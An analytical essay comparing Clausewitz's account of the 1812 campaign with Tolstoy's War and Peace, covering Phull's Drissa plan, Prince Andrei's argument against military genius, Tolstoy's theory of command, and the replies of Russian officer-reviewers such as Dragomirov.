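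Clausewitz thought Phull was right to put off the real resistance until the enemy was well inside the country. His main complaint was that the camp was only twenty old German miles (over ninety English miles) from the frontier, and a plan that works over a hundred German miles may be useless over thirty. Such a short retreat would hardly weaken the French, who had no fortresses in their way, and it gave the Russians little time to gather men. Phull and the tsar hoped to bring the first army up to 130,000, but only about 10,000 reinforcements came, which left it at roughly 100,000. Clausewitz added that the tsar may have deceived himself about the numbers, in which case Phull was less to blame.

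He saw no real advantage in Bagration's attack either. Troops sent behind the enemy would be unavailable in front of him, and the French had only to turn a proportionate force to meet them. Phull's plan could work only if Napoleon marched up to the camp and failed to respond sensibly to the army behind him.

In the novel, other officers object to the camp itself. People at headquarters regard it as a masterpiece of tactical science until Colonel Michaud rides round it with the tsar and tells him it is an absurdity that could destroy the Russian army. Marquis Paulucci, an Italian in Russian service, calls it a trap and says that whoever recommended it deserves the lunatic asylum or the gallows. Michaud objects that the river is behind the camp. An army retreating in a hurry would have to crowd over a few bridges, and an enemy that had crossed elsewhere might be waiting on the far bank. Pfuel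 insists that the river makes the camp strong, presumably because the camp would be hard to attack from behind.

Clausewitz did not oppose fortified camps in principle. In *Attack on an Entrenched Camp*, he says that an attack on a good one will generally fail. But an enemy with plenty of men need not attack a camp if he can go round it. In another chapter of *On War*, reprinted by HackerNoon as *Strong Positions and Entrenched Camps*, Clausewitz says that entrenchments can hardly make a position unassailable unless the camp rests on a fortress, and Drissa had none.

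A false report that the French were moving round the camp led the tsar to assemble his advisers. According to Wikiwand, this council met on 1 July (13 July in the Western calendar) and rejected Phull's plan. The army then left the camp without fighting a battle there and retreated east. Later that month Clausewitz took part in the fighting retreat from Vitebsk, where, according to the historian Donald Stoker, he won a decoration for bravery.

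The tsar left the army too. Tolstoy describes a group of experienced statesmen who blamed the confusion at headquarters on the tsar's presence, because he did not take command but everyone had to guess which pieces of advice were really his orders. They thought the worst commander, if independent, would do better than the best one with the monarch present. Tolstoy calls these men reasonable. But if independence would help a commander so much, his orders must have some effect on the result, which is hard to reconcile with Tolstoy's denial of command.

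Phull's reputation then fell and recovered. Many Russian officers denounced him after Napoleon took Moscow, and he eventually left for Britain by way of Sweden. (He can't have left at once, because Clausewitz talked to him in St Petersburg in November, when the French were already retreating. Phull told him that no good would come of it.) But in December 1813 the tsar wrote to Phull, crediting him with the plan that saved Russia and Europe. Clausewitz thought instead that the campaign had "worked out its own form", that Phull's idea had only accidentally given it its direction, and that people credited Phull with a larger share than a man of his character could have had. Here Clausewitz agrees with Tolstoy, who constantly complains that people find an author for a result after it has happened.

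### Pfuel and his theory

Tolstoy shows Pfuel through the eyes of Prince Andrei. Pfuel is a short, thin, big-boned man in a Russian general's uniform that fits him like fancy dress. He has brushed his hair flat at the temples but left it sticking up in tufts at the back. He hurries through the room, anxious to finish bowing and sit down in front of a map, where he will feel at home. Prince Andrei has never seen him before but finds him familiar, because he met similar theorists, such as Weyrother, among the generals of 1805. Pfuel is the most complete example of the type he has seen.

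Tolstoy then compares nations by their self-confidence. A Frenchman is sure of his charm and an Englishman of his country's institutions. An Italian is confident because he is excitable and forgets other people, and a Russian because he knows nothing and does not believe anything can be known. The German's confidence is the worst, because he invents a science and takes it for absolute truth. This is an ethnic joke rather than an argument, though the Russian's view is close to the one Prince Andrei reaches about war in the next chapter.

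Pfuel's science is a theory of oblique movements, which he deduced from the wars of Frederick the Great. Frederick liked to hold back one wing of his army and throw the other against the enemy's flank, as he did at Leuthen. More recent wars do not fit the theory, so Pfuel calls them barbarous collisions. He thinks both sides made so many blunders that these were not really wars and are useless as material for science. He helped to plan the Prussian campaign of 1806, and he blames its disastrous end on others who departed from his theory. Failures please him, since he takes each one as further proof that the theory is right.

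Pfuel can always blame a failure on people not following his plan, because no army carries out a plan exactly, as Clausewitz's idea of friction explains. A theory that holds only if everybody follows it to the letter may be true, but it doesn't help a general whose battalions arrive late. Plans do sometimes fail because people did not carry them out, but for this to be more than an excuse, the planner must have said beforehand which departures the plan could tolerate. At the council, Pfuel instead maintains that he has foreseen everything that could happen, and also that all the present difficulties come from people not doing as he said. These claims conflict, because if he had foreseen everything, he would have foreseen that people would not follow his plan.

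Clausewitz's own description of Phull is in places remarkably close to Tolstoy's. Clausewitz's Phull has lived in seclusion, with Caesar and Frederick as his heroes, and recent wars have made no impression on him. He has built a "one-sided and meagre system of war" that cannot stand up to philosophy or history. After the defeat of 1806 he laughs like a madman. The wording is similar too. Clausewitz heard that in 1797 Phull had said he no longer troubled about anything, because everything was going to the devil, and Tolstoy's Pfuel remarks after 1806 that he always said the whole affair would go to the devil.

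But the two portraits differ over what was wrong with Phull. Tolstoy's Pfuel has an unshakeable confidence, while the man Clausewitz knew was yielding by nature and had argued himself into a firmness he did not possess. Clausewitz says he had never met anyone who lost his head so easily, and that the smallest practical difficulty overwhelmed Phull. This illustrates his point that resolution is not the same as intelligence, since Phull had plenty of understanding and cultivation but had never tested himself against events. Tolstoy also gives Pfuel an outlandish appearance, while Clausewitz says Phull had no eccentric manners and so did not strike people as odd.

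Tolstoy and Clausewitz also disagree about Phull's power. According to Tolstoy, Pfuel had persuaded the tsar to believe in his plan and "was directing the whole business of the war". Clausewitz describes an isolated man with no authority, office or aides, who never exchanged a word with Barclay. Phull received no reports and knew about the army only what the tsar had told him. In his memoranda he sometimes had to identify a commander by where he was posted because he did not know the man's name. In six years in Russia he had not learned any Russian. Clausewitz thinks it took an inconceivable degree of folly to try to run a war from such a position, and compares Phull to a sleepwalker who is safe on the roof until he wakes up. Clausewitz is probably more reliable on these points because he was there, though he wrote after the plan had failed and may have wanted to distance himself from his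 old chief.

Clausewitz says that Pfuel passed for a genius in Prussia, and that the tsar regarded him as a kind of abstract genius to whom he could give no definite job. In the novel, the courtiers also call Pfuel a genius, then suggest a compromise between his plan and everyone else's. Clausewitz and Tolstoy both knew that a court can call someone a genius who has never won anything. Clausewitz thought the court had misjudged Pfuel, while Tolstoy thought no commander deserved the word.

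### The one disinterested man

Tolstoy also respects Pfuel. He divides the people at headquarters into eight parties and a ninth that is just forming. The first consists of Pfuel and other believers in a science of war. The second, mostly Russians, wants to stop sticking pins into maps and fight. One of its members, General Ermolov, is famous for joking that he had asked the tsar, as a favour, to make him a German. Others want peace or a particular commander. The eighth party outnumbers the rest by ninety-nine to one, and its members want only money, medals and promotion. They may agree with Pfuel one day and with his opponent the next, or shout at a council to be noticed.

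Pfuel is out of place at Tolstoy's council. General Armfeldt proposes a new position, apparently to show that he too can have an opinion, and young Count Toll reads out another scheme from a notebook. Pfuel only snorts until the chairman asks for his view in the tsar's name, then gets up and rapidly argues that nothing can go wrong with the camp. Wolzogen, a German officer and his go-between with the court, struggles to keep up with him in French. When Wolzogen turns to him for confirmation, Pfuel shouts at him too, like a man in a brawl who hits his own side.

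Yet Prince Andrei sympathises with Pfuel more than with anybody else in the room. Pfuel wants nothing for himself and hates no one. He only wants to see the army carry out a plan he has worked on for years. He is also the only person there who is not frightened of Napoleon, whose name the others keep using to attack each other's proposals. To Pfuel, Napoleon is one more barbarian who ignores the theory. Pfuel knows he is about to fall from favour, and Prince Andrei pities him for losing his one chance to prove the theory to the world in a huge experiment.

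The tribute matches Clausewitz's own account, which says that no one could imagine "a more disinterested character" and that Phull hated falsehood and meanness. Phull's honesty did not improve his judgment, and it may have made him harder to resist, since all but a few of the tsar's advisers obviously wanted something.

In the novel the council's quarrelling leads nowhere, and Prince Andrei is amazed at everything he hears. Mikhail Dragomirov, a Russian officer who reviewed the novel, thought this naive. As Orwin recounts in *War and Peace from the Military Point of View*, Dragomirov agreed that no plan could have come out of such a discussion, but said that a commander uses councils to test and adjust a plan he has already chosen. The real council seems to have done roughly that, since the Russians tested Phull's plan there and dropped it. Dragomirov also called Prince Andrei "Pfühl as a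 dilettante", because Andrei had learned war from Prussian theory and, when battles did not follow it, had decided that all detailed planning was nonsense.

### The evening before Borodino

Clausewitz appears in Book 10. Prince Andrei, now commanding a regiment, is talking to Pierre when two officers ride by. He recognises them as Wolzogen and Clausewitz and overhears them speaking German. One says that the war must extend over a wider space and that he cannot praise this view too highly. The other agrees that, since the only aim is to weaken the enemy, one can't take the losses of private persons into account. Tolstoy doesn't say who speaks which line.

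Prince Andrei's father, son and sister were living in that space, at the family estate of Bald Hills, when the retreating Russians left it to the French. By the time the riders pass, the French have wrecked the estate and his father is dead. The riders are discussing as a matter of method what has already happened to Andrei's family, and his father is one of the people they call private persons. Andrei says that Germans like these have handed all of Europe to Napoleon and have now come to teach the Russians.

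Prince Andrei was already angry with Germans before Clausewitz and Wolzogen appeared. He had been telling Pierre about Barclay, whom he counts as a German and who had led the retreat until Kutuzov took over. Barclay had forbidden the troops to take firewood or hay from country they were about to abandon, and at Smolensk he ordered another retreat after the Russians had held the French for two days. Prince Andrei admits that Barclay judged the military danger correctly, because the French were stronger and might have outflanked him. But the men were fighting on Russian soil for the first time, and he thinks Barclay failed to consider that their success had made them ten times stronger. He compares Barclay to an excellent German valet. A son is glad of such a man in ordinary times, but when his father is dying he sends the valet away and does the nursing himself, however clumsily.

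Prince Andrei's objection is therefore partly intellectual and partly moral. Careful planners leave out the spirit of the men, which he thinks decides battles, and the people who live where the armies march. The moral objection does not depend on the intellectual one, because even if trading space for time is the best way to beat Napoleon, people live on the land the army gives up.

A minute later, though, Prince Andrei says he would take no prisoners, which is harsher than anything the riders have said. He compares chivalry in war to a lady who faints when she sees a calf killed but enjoys eating it with sauce. He thinks armies should fight only when the cause is worth certain death, and then without pretending that war is a game. *On War* opens with a similar warning that in something as dangerous as war, the mistakes that come from kindness are the worst.

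### Does the satire hit Clausewitz?

Tolstoy had some grounds for grouping Clausewitz with the German theorists, because from his appointments alone he looked like one of Phull's men. The tsar made him Phull's adjutant on the recommendation of Gneisenau, another Prussian officer, according to Gateway to Russia's *How famous German military theorist von Clausewitz fought for Russia*. After Phull resigned, Clausewitz moved to the staff of Count Pahlen, according to History of War's *General Karl Philipp Gottlieb von Clausewitz, 1780-1831*. Pahlen led a cavalry corps, and Stoker says that Clausewitz was its chief of staff.

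Clausewitz was one of Phull's critics. He objected to the Drissa plan, to the system behind it and to the idea that such a man should advise on a war at all. In the rest of his work he also rejected Pfuel's kind of theory, since he denied that there could be a science of war. Prince Andrei's remark that German heads contain only theories not worth an eggshell is unfair to Clausewitz, the one rider who had spent years attacking such theories.

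Clausewitz, at least, really held the opinion about extending the war that Tolstoy attributed to the two officers. He thought Phull's retreat far too short, and his opinion turned out to be sound, since the much longer retreat that followed left Napoleon deep in Russia with a shrinking army. Tolstoy disliked the indifference he imagined going with that opinion.

Herberg-Rothe distinguishes the early Clausewitz from the later one. A review on the website Simply Charly quotes him from a collection of essays on *War and Peace* edited by Rick McPeak and Donna Orwin. In his account, the early Clausewitz held an "existential" view of war, in which people fight for their identity and survival, and this was comparable to Tolstoy's view in the novel. The later Clausewitz held an "instrumental" view, in which people fight for interests, and Tolstoy criticises this view.

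If Herberg-Rothe is right, the overheard remark about private persons in Tolstoy's cameo would suit the older author of *On War* better than the Clausewitz who was at Borodino. The older Clausewitz says little about such losses, although he never says that they do not matter. The younger had given up his career because he would not fight for Napoleon, at a time when, by his own account, almost everybody in Berlin thought the Prussians who wanted to resist were half mad. His reasons for being in Russia were very like Prince Andrei's.

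### Had Tolstoy read him?

Scholars disagree about whether Tolstoy had read *On War*. McPeak, who taught at West Point, thinks Tolstoy "probably never read Clausewitz". Gaddis thinks he could well have read the book before he wrote the novel in the 1860s, and that if he did, the cameo suggests he misunderstood it, as many other readers have. Herberg-Rothe says Tolstoy did not recognise in the novel that Clausewitz was more than a theoretician and had also served as a soldier against Napoleon. These remarks by McPeak and Herberg-Rothe do not contradict each other, though Simply Charly describes a serious dispute between the two. Someone who had never read *On War* would be quite likely to take its author for a mere theoretician.

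Clausewitz's cameo is weak evidence that Tolstoy had read *On War*. Any staff officer might have made either remark in 1812, and neither touches on friction or genius, the parts of the book closest to the novel's concerns. If Tolstoy had read the chapter on friction, he would have found Clausewitz describing the gap between plans and battles much as he does himself. He might still have disliked Clausewitz, but he would hardly have paired him with Pfuel's interpreter. The likeness between their descriptions of battle doesn't settle the question either, since both men had been under fire and could have drawn on their own experience.

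Tolstoy certainly read histories of the campaign. His annotated copy of Modest Bogdanovich's history of the 1812 war survives at his estate. Orwin describes a note he made in it next to a letter from Bagration to an adviser of the tsar, saying that Bagration knew the tsar would read the letter and so weighed every word. Tolstoy then put this sentence into the novel. The motive is Tolstoy's guess, and Orwin thinks it a good one. Tolstoy presumably worked the same way with the two riders, learning from some history that these German officers were with the army and inventing the conversation himself. In an article about the novel he claimed that he could produce sources for his historical figures and events, though a source for Clausewitz's presence would not establish what he said.

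The portrait of Pfuel is the strongest sign that something of Clausewitz's writing had reached Tolstoy. The mad laughter in 1806, the devil, the wars that made no impression and the disinterested character are all in Clausewitz's account of 1812, which appeared a few years after his death. This doesn't prove that Tolstoy read the account, since other people knew the real Phull and a historian could have passed the details on. But if Tolstoy did draw on it, even at second hand, part of his satire of the German theorists came from Clausewitz, who was one of its targets.

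## Prince Andrei's argument against genius, and the officers who answered it

Prince Andrei reaches his conclusion about genius at the council in the Drissa camp, while the generals are shouting at each other. In less than a page, Tolstoy presents the argument as a private thought that has often occurred to Andrei during his service and now seems to him obviously true.

### The thought at the council

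Prince Andrei argues that there can be no science of war, and therefore no such thing as a military genius, because nobody can know or define the conditions of a future battle. Nobody can measure the strength of the forces either, because it changes with the mood of the men. When a brave, jolly lad at the front shouts "Hurrah!" and no coward shouts that they are cut off, a detachment of five thousand is worth thirty thousand. Andrei thinks this happened at Schöngrabern, a rearguard action in the autumn of 1805. He says that at Austerlitz, about two weeks later, fifty thousand men ran from eight thousand. Finally, he argues that everything depends on countless conditions whose importance becomes clear only at one particular moment, and nobody knows when that moment will come.

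The debate at the council seems to support Prince Andrei's argument. One general says the French have cut the Russian army in half, and another says the Russians have caught the French between two fires. Andrei thinks their plans are all good and all bad, and that only a trial could show the advantages of any of them.

Andrei also explains why people believe in genius. He does not think it takes genius to have bread brought up on time or to tell one man to go right and another left. But military men have pomp and power, and flatterers credit the powerful with qualities they do not have. The best generals Andrei has known were stupid or absent-minded. He ranks Prince Bagration first, and says Napoleon himself admitted it. He remembers Napoleon's own face at Austerlitz as limited and self-satisfied. He thinks a good commander should lack love, tenderness and philosophical doubt, and should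 be convinced that his work is very important, or he would not have the patience for it. In Andrei's view, success depends on the man in the ranks who shouts "Hurrah!" or "We are lost!" The next day he asks the tsar for a post with the troops, which permanently ends his standing at court.

Andrei's argument is partly inconsistent. If Bagration was the best general, then some generals are better than others, and the conviction and patience Andrei asks for might be part of the reason. Schöngrabern is also an awkward example, because the detachment that was worth six times its number there was commanded by Bagration, the general Andrei most admires. That makes it hard to give all the credit to the lad who shouted.

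The point about flattery is a good reason to distrust a general's reputation. It explains how people could come to believe in genius even if there were none, but it does not show that there is none, because people also flatter generals who have real ability.

### From "no science" to "no genius"

Clausewitz would accept most of Andrei's argument up to the claim that war cannot be a science. Gaddis quotes his conclusion that no formula "universal enough to deserve the name of law" can cover anything as changeable as war. Sokolski (2014), in *Engels i Tołstoj*, gives two reasons why Clausewitz thought war could never become a kind of algebra. No plan can allow for every circumstance, so chance always plays a part. The result also depends on how much the two sides want to win, which nobody can estimate well until the fighting starts and which changes suddenly even then. Andrei gives nearly the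 same reasons at Drissa.

Yet Clausewitz concludes that judgment matters most where rules fail. Someone can therefore accept Andrei's premises and reject his conclusion. Andrei also needs to show that where nobody can calculate the result, nobody can judge it better than anyone else. This is true of roulette, where no system beats an honest wheel and no player has a gift for guessing the number. Andrei says that no one can foresee the state of the armies a day ahead or gauge the force of a detachment. If he means that no one can do this exactly, he is right, but his conclusion does not follow. It would follow if no one could do it even slightly better than other people, but his examples show only that results are sometimes very surprising.

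He returns to the subject on the eve of Borodino. When Pierre calls somebody a skilful commander, Andrei asks him what that means, and Pierre says it is someone who foresees all contingencies and the enemy's intentions. Andrei replies that this is impossible. When Pierre mentions the saying that war is like chess, Andrei agrees, with "this little difference", that a chess player may think over each move for as long as he likes. He adds that a knight is always worth more than a pawn, but in war nobody can rely on a division to be stronger than a battalion, or a battalion stronger than a company.

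Both differences are real, although Andrei exaggerates, since a division contained many battalions. They also rule out the skilful commander as Pierre defines him. But Clausewitz admired the general who acts well on an uncertain judgment. He never required a genius to foresee everything, so Andrei's reply to Pierre does not address the skill Clausewitz had in mind.

Clausewitz thought war was most like a game of cards. Chance deals the hands and nobody sees what the others hold, but good players still win more than bad ones in the long run. A player who wins 60 per cent of his hands against an ordinary opponent will win most of the hands about 68 per cent of the time if they play five, and about 85 per cent of the time if they play twenty-five. Someone who watched a single hand could easily think it was all luck. Sokolski, who takes his reading of Clausewitz from the philosopher W. B. Gallie,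 adds that commanders also have a gambler's vices. They raise the stakes to outbid the enemy, and they come to believe their own bluffs.

Clausewitz's reasoning also has a gap. Where rules fail, there is room for judgment, but it does not follow that anybody's judgment is good. A roulette player also has to choose without rules. So the absence of a science of war cannot settle the question for either man. The answer depends on whether some generals consistently make better decisions than others.

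A general who cannot predict the decisive moment may still recognise it when it comes, which is roughly what Clausewitz means by coup d'oeil. Andrei's remark about that moment therefore doesn't make his case unless he also argues that a commander cannot recognise it. He never does, but the narrator comes close in his account of Borodino, which Gaddis quotes. In that account, the reports that reached Napoleon were all false. Nobody in the middle of the battle could tell what was happening, many of the adjutants never got to the fighting and repeated what others had told them, and things changed while an adjutant rode the mile or so back. Napoleon's orders were therefore out of date or impossible to carry out, and the marshals who were closer did little better.

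This argument is much stronger than Andrei's because it explains why even excellent judgment might be useless to a commander-in-chief once a battle has begun. But it depends on how far away he is and how fast news travels, so it may apply to some battles and not others. It also doesn't cover what he decided before the battle, when he had more time.

### Tolstoy on orders

Fabre's *Theirs to reason why*, an article on war and philosophy, describes Prince Andrei on the eve of Borodino as Tolstoy's mouthpiece, "in that scene at least". The qualification is sensible, because the narrator and Andrei do not always agree. Andrei thinks that men in the ranks decide battles, and he joins a regiment in order to be useful. The narrator calls all men of action, including the soldiers, involuntary instruments of history, so in his view Andrei has no more influence with his regiment than he had at headquarters.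 Andrei also has personal reasons for scorning Napoleon, who was his hero until he lay badly wounded at Austerlitz. The narrator's views are more considered. The French historian Sorel, in *Tolstoï historien*, a lecture of 1888, thought that Tolstoy had worked out his philosophy of history consciously.

The narrator's fullest case against command comes in the second epilogue, after Andrei's death. He first points out that no command ever covers a whole series of events. Tolstoy writes that Napoleon could not have ordered the invasion of Russia and never did. One day Napoleon ordered papers sent to Vienna, Berlin and Petersburg, the next day he issued decrees to the army and the fleet, and so on through millions of commands. Historians afterwards lump the events together as the invasion and the commands as Napoleon's will.

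The narrator then argues that obstacles prevent most orders from taking effect, and that only those that happen to fit the course of events are carried out. After the event, people forget the other orders and take these few for its cause. Tolstoy's example is the invasion of England. Napoleon gave orders for it throughout his reign and spent more time and effort on it than on anything else, but never attempted it. He did invade Russia, although he often said he wanted Russia as an ally. Tolstoy compares this to stencilling, in which the figure appears because the painter covers the whole stencil, whichever side he starts from.

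In the next chapter Tolstoy describes men hauling a log. Each suggests how and where to haul it, the log ends up going as one of them said, and so he seems to have given the order. Tolstoy also compares leaders to the wave in front of a moving ship. The wave is always ahead, whichever way the ship turns, and from a distance it seems to lead.

Tolstoy has described what is now usually called survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only from the cases that survived. Readers of a general's successful orders should ask how many others came to nothing. But people would remember the successful orders whether commands had a considerable effect or none, so history would look much the same either way. Tolstoy has therefore weakened one kind of evidence for command without finding any against it. Better evidence would be the share of their orders that different generals got carried out.

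Tolstoy denies that some generals can judge better than others which orders are possible, because he thinks nobody can know this, even in the simplest event. That is too strong, since an officer who tells his company to turn left can be fairly sure that it will. Other orders are much more doubtful, and a general who can tell which are which will give fewer impossible ones. Tolstoy's example of the planned invasion of England does not really help him either. Napoleon assembled an army on the Channel coast for the invasion, then marched it against Austria in 1805, so his orders had enormous consequences, though not the ones he first intended.

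The log example supports Clausewitz more than Tolstoy realised. If each man hauls in the direction he prefers, the log will hardly move. Somebody has to decide where it is going and when to pull, and it may then go that way because he said so. Tolstoy misses this because he measures people's part in an event by their physical work. He pictures an army as a cone, with the soldiers at the base, who do the stabbing and burning and never give an order, and the commander-in-chief at the point, who only gives orders. He concludes that power is a relation in which the more a man expresses opinions and justifications of what people are doing together, the less he takes part in it. But Tolstoy's picture, which has a wave, leaves out the helmsman, who decides where the ship goes while doing nothing to drive it forward.

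The narrator ends more mildly than he began. The holder of power seems to cause an event morally, and those who obey him cause it physically, so Tolstoy places the cause in "the union of the two". That would give a general some of the credit. But Tolstoy immediately adds that the idea of a cause does not apply to such events, which would deny credit to the soldiers too.

### The first reviews

The volume that took the story as far as Borodino came out in 1868, and Russian officers quickly responded. Orwin discusses four of them and says that *Military Review*, the army's most prestigious journal, printed three reviews of the novel that year. Some veterans of 1812 were still alive. Lyovin (2024), in *Responses to the novel War and Peace by L.N. Tolstoy*, says that A. S. Norov responded first, accusing Tolstoy of distorting history and showing Russian officers in a bad light.

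The reviewers especially disliked the essays on history, in which political and military leaders are "history's slaves". Captain N. A. Lachinov complained that on this view public service had no meaning, and the people in an event were only labels dangling from it. Orwin points out that the view applied as much to the modest front-line officers whom these readers loved in the novel as to the generals. Tushin, who keeps his battery firing at Schöngrabern, would deserve no more credit than an adjutant who lies about having been in an attack. These objections show that the doctrine is unwelcome to soldiers, but not that it is false. The reviewers also believed in some grand design behind events. Colonel A. N. Vitmer, a follower of Hegel, thought that progress was certain but that individuals on the battlefield decided how and when it came.

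Lieutenant-General Modest Bogdanovich, whose history of 1812 Tolstoy owned and annotated, reviewed the novel as a professional historian. He relied on official documents and had already angered veterans by refusing to trust their memoirs. He thought Tolstoy made up whatever facts he needed, and would never have belittled great men like Napoleon and Alexander I if he had studied the documents.

Tolstoy replied to such criticism in the article "A Few Words Apropos of the Book *War and Peace*". Ivashchenko's (2016) study of the novel's historical sources, *К вопросу об исторических источниках романа-эпопеи Л. Н. Толстого «Война и мир»*, summarises his argument. Historians of a battle rely mainly on the commanders' reports, and Tolstoy thought that these always contain a necessary lie, because they have to describe in a few words what thousands of frightened and excited men did over several miles.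 The men then read the official version, and a month or two later they describe the battle as the report does.

This is a serious objection to Bogdanovich's method. Commanders write the reports, so a history based on those reports will tend to show commanders in control. Tolstoy's own sources were biased too. He preferred memoirs, letters and conversations with people who had been there, and people in the middle of a battle usually cannot see what the general is doing. But he also used written history. Ivashchenko cites a list of the books he used for the novel, 44 in Russian and 30 in French.

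Tolstoy and Bogdanovich also disagreed about Kutuzov. Near the end of the novel, Tolstoy cites Bogdanovich's history by name, describing it as a work written on orders from above that calls Kutuzov "a cunning court liar" whose blunders threw away a complete victory. Although Tolstoy did not believe in great men, he was furious at this treatment of Kutuzov by Bogdanovich, who generally defended them. According to Ivashchenko, Bogdanovich used Clausewitz in his history and valued his impartial, critical view of events. This is one way Clausewitz's description of Phull could have reached Tolstoy.

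Vitmer, a professor at the General Staff academy, treated the volume strictly as a work of history, because he thought the artist in Tolstoy had given way there to the historian and philosopher. He called Tolstoy a self-taught man who had got above himself. In the second part of his review he found many mistakes in the account of Borodino, and he also corrected the sizes of armies. According to Orwin, he showed in one place that Tolstoy had misdated events which, correctly dated, showed how much leaders mattered, contrary to Tolstoy's argument. Dating errors damage Tolstoy more than they would most novelists, because his theory of orders depends on whether a command came early enough to have caused a movement.

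### Dragomirov's reply

Mikhail Dragomirov, a tactics specialist who taught future staff officers, wrote the longest and best of the reviews. According to the short biography *Mikhail Ivanovich Dragomirov*, he accompanied the Prussian army in the war of 1866, saw its victory at Königgrätz, and became a major-general in 1868. Ivanova (2021), in *Scientific and journalistic heritage of M.I. Dragomirov polemical aspect*, calls the review his most famous polemic. It lasted well enough to appear in French translation in Paris in 1896, as *"Guerre et paix" de Tolstoï au point de vue militaire*. One surviving copy of the translation belonged to Philippe Pétain, the French general of the First World War.

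Dragomirov agreed with Tolstoy that the spirit of the troops decides battles and that will counts for more in them than thought. Ivanova reports that he thought bayonet fights were so rare because the men's instinct of self-preservation usually overcame their spirit before the two sides could meet. He admitted that a soldier might prefer the novel to a history. He compared Tolstoy's battles to a landscape painting and the historian's to a map, which shows far more but looks dead even to a trained eye.

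His main reply to Tolstoy, as Orwin reports it, is that a battle has two phases. In the first, the senior commanders have the troops fully under their influence. In the second, the troops fight on their own as well as they can, and a general can do little except direct the forces he still controls and keep up morale. Tolstoy describes the second phase very well but treats it as the whole battle.

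Dragomirov then explains that a disposition sets goals, which any competent general knows the army will not fully achieve unless the battle ends quickly. It also tells officers what the general is trying to do, so that they can act sensibly on their own when things go wrong. By this standard, the French failure to carry out any of Napoleon's orders to the letter at Borodino is not very damaging. The disposition quoted in the novel supports Dragomirov, because it says that once the attack has begun, further orders will follow according to the enemy's movements, which a rigid blueprint would not allow.

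Dragomirov's reply does not cover everything in Tolstoy's account. Napoleon chose the positions of his guns before the battle, when according to Dragomirov he was in full control, yet the shells did not reach the Russians. The natural answer is that a better order would have put the guns within range, which implies that generals' orders matter and that the ability to give good ones is worth having. The same chapter offers some evidence for this. When General Campan proposed to take his division through a wood, Marshal Ney remarked that this was dangerous and might disorder the troops. Napoleon agreed to the plan anyway. The next day the division came out of the wood, had to re-form under grapeshot, and fell back. Tolstoy tells the story to show that plans fail, and does not seem to notice that Ney had predicted the failure.

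In the same chapter Tolstoy says that Napoleon needed no genius to see where to attack, because the weak point of the Russian line was obvious to anyone, soldier or civilian. This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with Andrei's claim that all plans are good and all are bad until someone tries them.

Andrei had sneered at the idea that a man might be a genius because he could get bread brought up on time. Dragomirov answered that a commander has to foresee where to send both rations and troops, and that morale depends on many things besides courage, including weapons, numbers, position, extreme heat or cold, and the leader's ability to motivate his men. If he is right, a general affects his army's spirit every time he feeds it well or badly, so Tolstoy cannot treat spirit and generalship as rival explanations. Dragomirov also insisted on intensive training, so that habit would carry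 men through panic. Orwin observes that Tolstoy says nothing about training, and that his soldiers simply turn up on the battlefield and perform.

Dragomirov's favourite method was to use the events of the story against the narrator's claims, and his best example is Nikolai Rostov's cavalry charge. From a hill, Rostov is one of the first to see French dragoons chasing Russian lancers in disorder. He feels that the French could not withstand a charge, but that it must come immediately or it will be too late. He tells the captain beside him that they could crush the French, then leads his squadron down the hill. The French turn and gallop away. Tolstoy comments that Rostov did not know how or why he did it, and that he acted as he did when hunting, "without reflecting or considering".

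Dragomirov objected that the reader has just watched Rostov think. Rostov saw, reckoned, decided and carried out his decision, only very quickly. This seems right, although Dragomirov may make it sound more deliberate than it was. A man can judge a situation correctly without being able to say how, and Clausewitz thought that much of what a genius does is only half conscious. On this reading, Tolstoy describes the episode accurately but wrongly supposes that because Rostov did not reflect, his mind had no part in it. In English translation, Tolstoy even gives Rostov a "keen sportsman's eye", which is very close to Clausewitz's coup d'oeil.

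Rostov is a character in a novel, and his charge cannot prove how real battles work. But it does show that Tolstoy, who had been under fire, found it natural to imagine an officer who recognises the decisive moment. The charge is also small. Rostov can see everything from his hill, leads the men himself, and acts without orders, so he expects a reprimand when his general later sends for him. Andrei could accept all this and still say that a commander-in-chief is useless.

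Kutuzov is therefore the more important case. The narrator says that Kutuzov despised intelligence and knowledge and relied on his age and experience. Dragomirov replied that experience is only what the mind has concluded from facts, so it consists of the intelligence and knowledge that Kutuzov supposedly despised. Andrei admires Kutuzov for listening to everything and forcing nothing. Dragomirov notices that Kutuzov also accepts what is useful in the reports he hears and rejects what he thinks harmful, which is how Napoleon said a general should behave in battle.

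Kutuzov's announcement at the end of Borodino that he will attack in the morning supports Dragomirov's argument even more strongly. Kutuzov makes it while angrily rejecting a gloomy report that Wolzogen has brought from Barclay. Dragomirov quoted the scene at length and remarked that "the author himself is often his own best critic". The scene seems to show a general deciding what his army will believe about the battle when nobody could be sure how it had gone. If Kutuzov was only voicing what the men already felt, as Tolstoy maintains, it is not clear why anyone needed to voice it.

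Dragomirov disliked Andrei and spent many pages on him. He thought Andrei had used his connections to get a place on Kutuzov's staff in 1805 without serving an apprenticeship, and called him "a little great man, capable of everything, but unfit for anything". This portrait may be partly true, but it doesn't answer Andrei's argument, whose merit doesn't depend on his character.

### What the officers missed

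Orwin thinks the officers were right about tactics and training, and that Tolstoy saw further into why men fight. Her main example is glory. Before Austerlitz, Andrei dreams of doing great deeds like Napoleon's, so that people will love him unconditionally and let him rule them. He seems to give up this dream after he is wounded. Yet at Borodino, when a shell spins beside him, he stays on his feet because he remembers that people are looking at him. The explosion fatally wounds him. Dragomirov says nothing about Andrei's heroism in either battle.

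Orwin suggests that officers did not want to examine a motive that kept them going. She compares them to a soldier in Tolstoy's first sketch of Sevastopol, who has lost a leg and says that the most important thing is not to think much. Clausewitz did think about the motive, and he objected to the hint of greed in the German words for it. Andrei's story suggests that the hint of greed is fair, since his courage is hard to separate from his need for admiration.

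Tolstoy may also have listened to Lachinov's complaint about labels. In February 1869 he published a volume introducing Platon Karataev, a peasant soldier who had volunteered to serve in place of a brother with children. Orwin thinks the volume develops Tolstoy's idea that people are free in their personal choices, while the consequences join a larger history that nobody controls. A soldier who kills an enemy to save his own life acts on his own impulse but does not control what follows. This idea gives some dignity back to Tushin and his battery, but it would not have satisfied the officers, because anyone who plans a war remains a tool of history.

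### What Clausewitz and Tolstoy share

Scholars who compare Clausewitz and Tolstoy usually begin with how they describe a battle. Clausewitz takes a newcomer from the general's hill down to the firing line, through increasingly heavy fire, and says that the light of reason bends differently there than in academic speculation. Tolstoy follows news in the opposite direction, back from the firing line, and shows it becoming untrue on the way. Clausewitz also warns that many reports in war contradict each other and that even more are false. Both thought that the will to fight could outweigh numbers, and both distrusted military systems.

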